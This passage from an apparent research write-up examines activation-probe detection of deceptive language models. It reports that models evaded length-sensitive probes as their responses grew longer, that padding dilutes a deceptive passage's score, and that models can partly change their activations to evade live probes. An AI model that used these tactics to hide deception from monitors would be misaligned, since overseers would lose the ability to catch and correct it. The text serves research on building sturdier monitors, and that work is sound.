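In one test, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted new detectors to the trained policies' own activations and measured undetected deception again. The rates matched those from the original models' activations to within the variation between runs. The policies' lies were therefore just as hard to detect from their own activations as from the original models', which suggests that the wording of the lies was the reason. But the test doesn't show whether a detector fitted before training would still have worked on the trained policies' activations.

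The policy-gradient argument applies to models of any size, but the amount of representation drift could vary with size. A larger model might need smaller internal changes to learn the same behavior, or it might have more ways to produce the same text from different activations. Wong and colleagues' live-probe experiments used a 4-billion-parameter model and did not compare sizes.

Longer responses may be a more immediate problem than model size. In early experiments, Wong and colleagues used probes that averaged activations over the whole response or read only the last token. Both kinds of probe were very sensitive to length, and the model easily evaded them as its responses grew longer during training. With averaging, a deceptive passage of 50 tokens makes up 25% of a 200-token response but only 2.5% of a 2,000-token one. Padding the response can therefore lower the score without making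 the passage less deceptive.

Wong and colleagues replaced these probes with one that computes features for each token and learns which tokens to weight most, so that a short passage can still produce a high score. How a probe weights tokens matters more for reasoning models, which often write thousands of tokens before answering. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not study reasoning models, and they warn that long chains of thought may make deception harder to detect.

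A sufficiently capable model might also evade a live probe by deliberately changing its activations. Models can already do this to a limited extent when prompted to, but *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) found that newer models in most families were worse at it than older ones.
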